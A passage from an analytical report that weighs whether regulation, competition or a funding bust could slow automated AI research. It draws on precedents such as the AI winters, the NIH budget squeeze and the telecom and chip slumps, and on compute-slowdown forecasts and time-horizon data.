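The other bills would restrict less of the loop. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could keep using an unapproved model for its own research. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown under that bill in certain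 emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if the new Congress passed it immediately, most of its rules would not take effect until July 2028. At the recent pace, the best models would have gained another 21 index points by then, and according to the tentative extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite, AI might already be carrying out months-long research projects.

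The act's emergency power would apply almost at once. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The executive branch has also acted quickly without new laws. Anthropic announced the June order and withdrew its models on the same day. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

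Testing before release also requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with new models. Suppose five companies each release a model every four months, and CAISI has just enough staff to test those 15 models a year. If faster research led each company to release a model every month, there would be 60 a year. Either three quarters of them would have to wait, or the tests would become much less thorough. A strict requirement would therefore hold back revenue more as research sped up, while a lenient one would hold it back less.

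### Whether competition would defeat the rules

A company or country that slows down gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, so many people doubt that strict rules on AI could last. Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support for this doubt. Just before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that neither company was stopping. Yet OpenAI paused again in September, even though its closest rival had not joined it in August. Competition did not prevent these short pauses, but it would probably make it very hard for a single company to sustain a long one.

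A law that applied to every American company would remove this problem within the United States. Chinese companies could still benefit, and Stratfor warned in June that limits on American models might give them a victory. Rivalry with China didn't stop the US government from restricting Anthropic and pressuring OpenAI that month, but the rivalry may help explain why the order against Anthropic lasted only 19 days.

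Regulation could be effective because there are very few companies to regulate. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. The chip supply is even more concentrated, because Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A government with influence over these suppliers can restrict foreign rivals as well as its own companies, and Moonshot's forecast suggests such restrictions have some effect.

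Enforcement is still difficult. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang claimed he was unaware of any diversion.

Better algorithms also weaken chip controls over time. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, then two years after the November rule took effect, 760 H100s will be able to do what would have taken about 6,800 at the start. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold to maintain the same restriction, and the rule would then cover many more companies.

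Data centres and very large training runs are the easiest things to regulate, because few companies are involved and the projects are hard to hide. The feedback loop itself is much harder to monitor, because a company can improve its algorithms on chips it already owns without building anything or releasing a model. An outside regulator might see no change until the next model appeared, so a limit on automated research would probably require inspectors inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

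## What earlier funding busts did to research

No investor or regulator has yet stopped a leading AI company's research for more than a few weeks, so the only evidence on longer interruptions comes from earlier technologies that lost their funding.

Accounts of those busts mostly record bankruptcies, lay-offs and share prices, which are poor measures of technical progress. Engineers from a bankrupt company can continue their work at a rival, and a company can survive by closing its laboratory. The relevant question for the feedback loop is whether the technology improved more slowly after funding fell.

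### The AI winters

AI researchers call periods when their funding collapsed "AI winters", and the first began in the early 1970s. By then, Britain's Science Research Council, which had helped pay for a large AI department at Edinburgh, was worried that the work wasn't delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Edinburgh also wanted a DEC-10, the American computer that most US researchers used, according to an overview of James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI. The Council had asked Lighthill, a mathematician who was not an expert in AI, to review the field.

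Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's letters that he spent 39 working days on the review and charged £491.40. Lighthill had some praise for practical automation and for computer models of the brain, but very little for the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. He wrote that in theorem proving, the number of combinations to search grew so fast that it cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. Agar argues that Lighthill had always believed the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the Council gave this supposedly independent review an early steer.

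In the United States, most AI funding came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At MIT in the 1960s, one DARPA project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). DARPA began to cut AI funding in the early 1970s, when researchers failed to deliver the thinking machines they had promised (Technology's Stories). Congress had also told the Pentagon to concentrate on research with a military purpose. From 1971 to 1976, DARPA spent about $15 million on software to understand speech. The best system, Harpy, handled about a thousand words with half the error rate DARPA had allowed, but the agency still ended the program.

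Nobody kept a general index of AI capability in those years, so chess ratings are the closest substitute. The best program was rated about 1,400 in 1967, 2,000 in the late 1970s and 2,550 in 1988. That is a gain of roughly 55 points a year both before and after the late 1970s, with no sign of an AI winter. But chess research was cheap, benefited directly from faster computers, and had willing support from universities, computer makers and Bell Labs.

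Other work also found new sponsors. IBM and Bell Labs continued with speech recognition. At Stanford in the early 1970s, Edward Shortliffe built MYCIN, which used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections and got 69% of its test cases right (Defense Media Network). But the robotics project at Edinburgh lost its funding, even though its robot could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them.

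Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge of his own report, later claimed that it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" because the university reorganised the department and moved its combative founder aside. In 1982 two Cambridge academics recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. In 1983, a decade after the report, Britain launched a £350 million computing programme that included AI, mainly in response to a large Japanese programme.

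A country can lose most of its research in a field without much effect on worldwide progress, as long as someone elsewhere funds the work. Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the report came out. He had trouble finding work in Britain and moved to California, and in 1986 he co-wrote the paper that popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks.

The second winter followed a much bigger boom. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a DARPA programme that spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and was meant to produce a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles. In the late 1980s, new managers at DARPA cut its AI work heavily. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers that specialised in running AI programs, collapsed at about the same time. Their makers failed because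 ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same programs for much less money.

Most of the money had gone to methods that relied on rules experts wrote by hand, and those methods stalled. Neural networks and statistical methods, which had received far less, kept improving. In 1989 a network at Bell Labs learned to read handwritten postcodes. Research that grew out of the driverless vehicle programme led to a van that steered itself for 98% of a trip across America in 1995. The bust may even have helped by moving people off an approach that had stopped working, but there is no way to check.

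Both winters also happened while computing as a whole was booming. According to the National Research Council, federal funding for computer science research rose from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, or about 14% a year. AI researchers could often continue their work under another name, and the computers they needed got faster because banks, offices and gamers were buying them. But AI is now the main reason companies buy the most advanced chips, so if spending on AI collapsed in the late 2020s, much of the money for better chips would disappear too.

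### Medical research after its budget doubled

The American government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of academic medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Then it practically froze the budget. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) follows what happened to researchers. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the budget rose by 66% during the boom, and by 2007 the freeze had reduced it by 10.9%.

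Their figures for the NIH's standard research grants, with new and experienced applicants added together, show how hard a small real cut can hit:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

In 2006 the NIH awarded fewer of these grants than before the boom, although its budget was almost twice as large. Scientists responded to worse odds by applying more often, and by 2007 they were submitting about two proposals for every grant they won. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology) that this may also make science more conservative, since researchers pick manageable topics that reviewers are likely to approve.

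Research can suffer badly when funding stops growing. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and a tenth of them leave each year, so it needs 100 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 100 scientists a year for five years, it takes in 200 newcomers in the first year and 240 in the fifth. Once it stops growing at 1,500 scientists, it needs only 150 newcomers a year, so openings fall by almost two fifths without any budget cut. At the NIH, this hurt young researchers who had trained during the boom. In AI, it would hurt chip makers, whose orders would plunge if AI companies only replaced old chips.

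It's much harder to find an effect on science. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate through the boom. Biomedicine's share of American scientific articles didn't rise either, even though its share of the money did. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study in which scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant published only slightly more than those who narrowly missed one. If these measures barely show the boom, they are too crude to detect the squeeze.

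Part of the explanation is that disruption grows faster than the expansion that causes it. Opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one, so Freeman and Van Reenen think the NIH would have got more science from the same money if it had spread it more evenly over time. Some of the last dollars spent in a boom therefore produce very little, and losing them does research little harm.

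Other studies do find losses when the cuts are larger. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, covers researchers from 22 American universities whose narrow fields suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding. These researchers published less and started fewer high-tech companies, but they patented more. One likely reason is that some turned to private sponsors, who want patents. The USC Schaeffer Center cites an estimate that a 40% cut to the NIH would mean 18% fewer drugs entering clinical trials after a decade. In medicine, then, the damage may be less than half as large as the cut and take ten years to appear. AI experiments take days or weeks, so a shortage of money would affect results far sooner.

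### Idle fibre and slower optics

In the late 1990s American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, many of them believing that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days when it was doubling about once a year. When investors lost confidence, lending stopped, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. That summer the head of the Federal Communications Commission told Congress that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value. By common estimates, less than 5% of the long-distance fibre was carrying any traffic.

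Internet users benefited from the bust because the fibre stayed in the ground and new owners bought it for a small fraction of what it had cost. William Norton, who tracked what network operators paid to carry traffic, estimated that the price in the United States fell from $675 per megabit per second in 2000 to $120 in 2003 and $12 in 2008. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, both using far cheaper capacity than was available in 2000.

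Research on optical transmission had a bad few years, though. Laboratories compete to send as much data as possible down one fibre, and their records, in terabits (trillions of bits) per second, make a simple index of progress:

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | 1 | 11 | 11-fold |
| 2001–2006 | 11 | 14 | 1.3-fold |
| 2006–2011 | 14 | about 100 | 7-fold |

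The pause coincided with severe funding cuts. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, reduced its research and development spending from about $3.5 billion in 2001 to $1.5 billion in 2003. But the bust doesn't fully explain the pause, because by 2001 the record-setting experiments had used most of the wavelengths that optical amplifiers could handle. Further gains required a more difficult way of encoding data, which researchers worked out in the mid-2000s.

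The glut of fibre may have done as much harm as the lack of cash. With so much fibre idle, hardly anyone wanted to pay for equipment that could send more data through each strand. An AI bust could have a similarly mixed effect, because second-hand chips would help surviving researchers but undercut the companies trying to design better ones.

The equipment that ended the pause also shows that research can continue after the company doing it fails. The Canadian company Nortel was the first to sell a system based on the new encoding, in 2008. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, and a rival, Ciena, bought the business and kept developing it.

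### Chips in 2001

Semiconductors are the closest parallel to AI. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing ones, so better chips speed up chip design. Sales of each generation also help pay for the factories that make the next. The industry therefore has versions of both the core loop and the economic loop, though people have always done much of the design work.

In 2001 its sales fell by almost a third. The table combines industry totals with figures from the annual reports of Intel, then the largest chip maker:

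| $ billion | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | 204 | 139 | 141 | 166 |
| Intel's revenue | 33.7 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 30.1 |
| Intel's research and development | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Intel's capital expenditure | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

Growth in chip density didn't slow down. Intel introduced manufacturing processes with features of 130 nanometres in 2001, 90 in 2003, 65 in 2005 and 45 in 2007. Each step roughly halved the area a transistor needed, so density kept doubling every two years. The Pentium 4 that Intel launched in February 2004 had more than five times as many transistors per square millimetre as the version from November 2000, partly because it contained more memory, which packs tightly.

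The 90-nanometre process is weak evidence by itself because its development began before the slump. But the later processes arrived on the same schedule, and engineers did much of the work on them while sales were still below their peak. Clock speeds did stop rising around 2004, but the cause was heat, which more money would not have fixed.

Intel's revenue fell 21% in 2001, but the company cut research spending by only 3% and then increased it. A chip maker that skips a generation has to sell outdated chips at a discount, so research was among the last things to cut. Intel could also afford the spending because it still made a profit of $1.3 billion that year.

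The Korean memory maker Hynix was close to bankruptcy in 2001 and couldn't buy the newest equipment, so its engineers got finer circuits out of the machines they already had. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation from an AI company that can't buy more chips.

Slumps did delay the move to larger wafers, the round slices of silicon on which factories make chips. Around 2000 the industry was preparing to move from 200-millimetre wafers to 300-millimetre ones, which have 2.25 times the area. Intel expected the larger size to cut the cost of each chip by about 30%. The industry had hoped to start in the late 1990s, but a slump in 1998 pushed the date back. Some companies began production around 2001, but others postponed their factories when sales collapsed. Intel stopped work on a 300-millimetre plant in Ireland that year and didn't open it until 2004. The new size didn't account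 for most of the industry's silicon until about 2008.

Density and wafer size responded differently because a denser chip is a better product even when sales are poor. A larger wafer mainly makes chips cheaper to produce in huge volumes, which is worth little to a company whose factories are half empty. Moving to larger wafers also required dozens of equipment makers to develop new tools years before their customers bought many of them. Remembering that wait, many of those suppliers were reluctant to pay for new tools again when Intel, Samsung and TSMC proposed moving to 450-millimetre wafers by 2012, and the change never happened.

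Better AI algorithms are like improvements in chip density, and giant data centres are like wafers. If the comparison holds, a bust would mostly delay the data centres, and companies would keep paying for research because their next products depend on it.

### Which companies cut research

These cases might have turned out well only because rich, well-established companies like Intel existed. Economists have studied much larger groups of companies to see which ones cut research when money is scarce.

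Total American spending on research and development fell in 2002, after the dot-com crash. This was the first fall in almost 50 years, but it lasted only a year, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of the government's science statistics. The total hides a big difference between young and mature companies. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) estimated how much high-tech companies' research spending depended on their profits and on the money they raised by selling shares. It found no significant effect for mature companies, but an effect on young ones so large that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s.

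If easy money caused most of the boom, research in 2000 was far above its usual level, and part of the later fall was a return to normal. Measuring the loss from the peak would therefore exaggerate it.

Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, examined what happens to start-ups in recessions. They matched 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017 with records of venture capital deals, then compared patents that companies applied for in recessions with patents from normal times. Start-ups with venture capital held about 3.6% of all patents, and in recessions their share fell by about a twentieth. Quality fell more noticeably:

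| | Normal times | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an early-stage start-up's patent is among the 1% most cited | about 3% | about 2% |
| Same chance for a late-stage start-up | no significant change | no significant change |
| Number of early-stage deals | | 30% lower |
| Number of late-stage deals | | no significant change |

In recessions, investors funded less adventurous companies and saved their money for the ones they already owned. Individual start-ups did not become less inventive, and early-stage companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no drop in quality. The retitled version of the study, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (2020), traces the effect to early-stage investments in start-up hubs.

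In booms, by contrast, investors backed riskier companies, not simply worse ones. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups first funded between 1985 and 2004. Start-ups from a busy quarter (the 75th percentile for deals) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those from a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile). But among start-ups that reached the stock market, those from the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on their first day. Start-ups from busier periods also had more patents and more citations to them.

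Inventions might have caused the booms by attracting investors. To rule this out, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money raised by buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Pension funds and universities tend to allocate money to private investments as a whole, so when buyout funds raise a lot, venture funds do too, even without new inventions. The pattern was even stronger when they looked only at the changes in venture funding that buyout fundraising predicted. In related theoretical work, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that extremely novel technologies may need a hot market to survive their early years, because investors won't back a project if they fear nobody else will help fund its later stages.

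A study by Bryan Hardy and Can Sever, described in ITIF (2020), found that in the four years after a banking crisis, patenting fell 9.3% more in industries that relied heavily on outside finance than in those that didn't. Other kinds of economic crisis had no such effect. In *Crisis Innovation*, Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti found a sudden and lasting fall in patents from independent technology entrepreneurs in the places the Great Depression hit hardest. They also found that innovation in a crisis can be more resilient than it looks.

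These results suggest that Google and Meta would probably keep their research going, because they are mature and have large profits. The evidence is mixed for OpenAI and Anthropic. They are young and depend on outside money, like the companies that Brown and colleagues found to be sensitive, but they are also about as late-stage as a start-up can be. With well over $100 billion each, they resemble the start-ups that raised money just before a recession. A bust that began in 2027 would probably spare their research for a while. It would hurt a small company with an unusual idea, such as an alternative to today's neural networks, much more. That would slow the feedback loop only if the next large improvement had to come from outside the big companies.

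### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the lasting damage in these cases came from losing people. When NIH funding tightened, the agency's own laboratories cut the number of lead researchers by 9%. People who leave science for another career rarely return, and training a replacement takes about a decade. An AI researcher can be saved as a file, so a company that can no longer afford to run 100,000 copies can run 10,000 and restart the other 90,000 when funding recovers, with no loss of knowledge.

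This advantage was only partly available in 2026, because people still chose the problems and judged the results. If they left during a bust, their knowledge would go with them. The copies also need chips to run, and a model doesn't learn while it is in storage. So automation should speed up recovery from a bust, but it wouldn't make research during the bust cheaper.

Leftover equipment would help recovery less after an AI bust than it did after the telecom bust. Fibre from 1999 was still useful 20 years later, and its capacity had grown because new lasers and receivers could send more data through the same glass. Chips don't improve in this way. If new chips did 40% more computing per dollar each year, a chip that sat idle for five years would do less than a fifth as much as a new one of the same price. The buildings and power connections would last for decades, but chips make up more than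 half the cost of an AI data centre. After a long bust, a buyer would get cheap electricity and a building that needed new chips, which would be useful, but much less so than what the telecom companies left behind.

Most of the research that survived these busts could also continue on a small scale. A few graduate students could build a chess program, and Hynix could experiment on old machines. But in October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Physicists couldn't replace it with a hundred smaller accelerators, because none would have reached the necessary energy. They found the Higgs boson, one of the main things the collider was meant to look for, in 2012 at a European machine with about a third of the collider's planned energy. If AI research needs experiments nearly as large as the biggest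 models, as in the pessimistic estimate by Whitfill and Wu, the collider is a better guide than the chess programs to how a funding bust would affect it.

The choice of cases is also biased towards technologies that recovered. AI, optical fibre and computer chips are famous because they did. A technology that lost its funding and never came back is unlikely to appear on a list of precedents for AI. One example is human exploration of the Moon. NASA's budget shrank after the mid-1960s, and nobody has walked there since the last Apollo crew left in 1972. The famous cases can therefore show how long a recovery took, but not how likely it was.

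This bias affects the statistical studies less. Howell and colleagues counted patents from companies that later failed as well as those that succeeded, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf included every bankruptcy in their sample. But neither study includes start-ups that never found an investor, and those are the companies most likely to be missing in a bust.

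## How large the delay would be and whether it would come in time

Earlier busts delayed some technologies by a few years and others hardly at all. For AI, the length of the delay would depend on how closely progress follows computing power, because most of the missing money would have been spent on it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate how long AI abilities would be delayed if computing power grew more slowly.

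### From slower spending to later abilities

They measure ability by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add:

horizon growth = *h* × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

Here *h* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute or efficiency rises by 1%.

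Efficiency follows the Jones model of innovation, with experimental compute in place of researchers. Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of experiments brings slower and slower growth. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of efficiency settles at a constant multiple of that rate, which can be called *m*. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate as each other, the two parts combine into one line:

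horizon growth = *h* × (1 + *m*) × growth of computing

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *h* at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for *m*, so each 1% of growth in computing lengthens the horizon by about 0.89%. As long as *h* and *m* stay constant, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the horizon.

The argument that *h* is constant is based on the steady growth of both horizons and OpenAI's research computing until 2025, which would be an odd coincidence if *h* had been changing. Whitfill and colleagues also checked it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. One value of *h* fitted all 30 data points well, though the gains levelled off a little among the largest models. When they let *h* fall to reflect this levelling off, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

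A much bigger assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to research. A million AI researchers would then discover no more than a thousand would with the same chips. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until one begins. The model therefore can't be evidence that slower spending would prevent one.

Adding human researchers changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI agents made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year, the same formula would give a slowdown of only slightly more than 25%.

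### The forecasts and what happened next

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Six doublings would bring that to 146 hours, nearly a working month. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, they would take 42 months and end in February 2029. If computing grew half as fast from the start, they would take 84 months and end in August 2032.

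The published forecast by Whitfill and colleagues is close to this. It uses OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period. In the six-doubling example, a slowdown that began only after the fourth doubling would cause a delay of 14 months instead of 42.

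Four of those six doublings have now happened, and they took about 15 months instead of 28. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The table applies the proportional rule from there, counting 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

| From November 2026, months to reach | Computing keeps its pace | Its growth halves | Its growth falls by three quarters |
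|---|---|---|---|
| A one-month horizon | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| A one-year horizon | 20 | 41 | 81 |

Even in the last column, the one-month horizon arrives in spring 2029, about when Whitfill and colleagues expected it without a slowdown. It would arrive in 2033 only if each remaining doubling took about three years.

The measurements are uncertain for tasks this long. METR's older set of tasks was unreliable above 16 hours, and as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks (METR 2026). The newer set adds longer and more open-ended tasks, so its results are only roughly comparable with those from 2025. Even if the true horizon were half as long as measured, the dates in the first column would move by less than four months.

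None of this tests what a slowdown would do, because growth in computing didn't slow. But it does raise a problem for the formula, because the horizon's growth rate nearly doubled while growth in computing did not accelerate, according to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Something other than chips must have changed, and there are two main candidates.

One is AI's own labour. METR examined Anthropic's internal records and estimated that AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson takes this as evidence against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, but not against one that takes effect later. The evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted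 most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

The other candidate is reinforcement learning. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI might be expected to have sped up again at about the same time, but it sped up only once. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

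If AI labour caused the speed-up, research has become less dependent on chips, and a funding stop would slow progress less than the formula implies. If reinforcement learning caused it, the gain may be one-time, and progress could afterwards follow computing power as closely as before.

### What falling loss shows about dependence on chips

In November 2026 OpenAI released data on pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. The data report pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better. To calculate it, one records the probability the model assigns to each token in a test text given the tokens before it, takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model receives the first three words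 and assigns a probability to "chocolate".

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics scored about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively.

In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because each further cut of the same size normally requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor than the last.

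The data don't establish that AI has begun to improve its own training and needs little new money to do so. OpenAI plotted loss against the date, so nobody outside the company can tell how much computing went into each model. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be much better evidence of how much the acceleration depends on chips.

Chips could explain much of the sevenfold figure. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research to a large stock of chips it had not been using to scale pretraining. If a company kept its training runs the same size for two years while its chips multiplied, then grew into all of those chips over the next six months, it would fit two and a half years of growth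 into half a year. That would look like a fivefold acceleration even though its chip supply had grown at the same rate throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That fits gw's account and also means the sevenfold figure compares 2026 with an unusually poor period.

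Some evidence points the other way. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz says a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing more efficiently rather than having more of it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released the data, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests that an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But people and AI could both have produced the efficiency gains, and the loss curve can't separate their contributions either.

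Part of the kink could also be a measurement error, a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that such an error explains the shape of the curve.

Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The broader indices show no matching break in 2026. In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, so better prediction doesn't always lead to better work (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring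 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The finding shows that one input to AI progress can speed up sharply within months, far less time than it takes to build a data centre. If gw is right, it also shows how much progress a company can get from chips that investors paid for much earlier.

### Clocks that run at different speeds

The feedback loop and the institutions that might restrain it work on very different timescales:

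| Process | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Putting a better algorithm to use | days |
| Training a large model | three months or more |
| Several years' progress in a software intelligence explosion | four months to a year |
| An executive order withdrawing a model | hours to days |
| Investors losing confidence | days to weeks |
| Customers' spending catching up with better models | roughly 6–21 months |
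| A government's first large purchase | about two years |
| New data centres, power plants and chip factories | one to five years |
| The SAFE AI Act's main rules, if Congress passed it in January 2027 | 18 months |

Even if investors decide quickly enough to keep up with a fast loop, most of the effect would come a year or more later, because they mainly control orders for new chips, which take that long to arrive.

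Suppose a company's computing power grows 2.2-fold a year and every expansion takes two years from order to opening. Investors refuse to fund any new orders during 2027, then agree to fund them again in January 2028. The table shows the company's computing power as a multiple of its January 2027 level.

| January | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 23 |
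| No new orders in 2027 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

The supply of chips is unaffected for two years. The shortage comes in 2029, a year after confidence has returned, and by then no amount of money can end it quickly. Anyone who watched the company's research through 2027 and 2028 would conclude that the investors had no effect on it.

The lag can be shorter than this. Lenders may abandon half-built sites, and a company can lose rented chips within months, as Anthropic would if SpaceX ended their contract. A company that can't pay its current bills loses computing power even faster.

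But the lag means investors would have to stop ordering chips well before companies ran short. If AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, as in the tentative extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite, then with a two-year lead time investors would have had to stop by mid-2026 to leave companies short at that point, and they kept ordering. In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. On that forecast, investors could stop as late as 2030 and still cause a shortage in time. Davidson says the evidence since then points strongly towards earlier dates.

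Research was still some way from full automation in autumn 2026. METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A sudden stop in 2027 would therefore probably begin before full automation, though its effects might not arrive until afterwards.

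### The same stop at three different times

The effect of a sudden stop can be measured by how long AI would take to gain 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in each of three cases. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the gain would take 18 months, roughly from the end of 2026 to mid-2028.

About half of the recent pace comes from better algorithms. Their efficiency triples each year, which is about 1.6 doublings, and each doubling adds roughly 4.5 points, so they contribute about 7 points a year. Larger training runs contribute the other 7. If the supply of chips stops growing, better algorithms alone have to provide all 21 points, which takes about 4.7 doublings in efficiency.

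In every case, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last, in line with the earlier estimate that the return to research is about 1. The two later cases assume that full automation makes algorithmic progress five times as fast, which brings the total to 42 points a year, three times the recent pace. Davidson expects full automation to bring two to three times the recent pace even without further acceleration, so these cases use the top of that range. The strengths of the core loop after automation, 0.8 and 1.2, are invented.

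| When chips stop growing | Core loop | Change in each doubling time | Months to 21 points at the starting pace | Months with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.59 | a third longer | 18 | 65 |
| After automation, loop below 1 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 6 | 9 |
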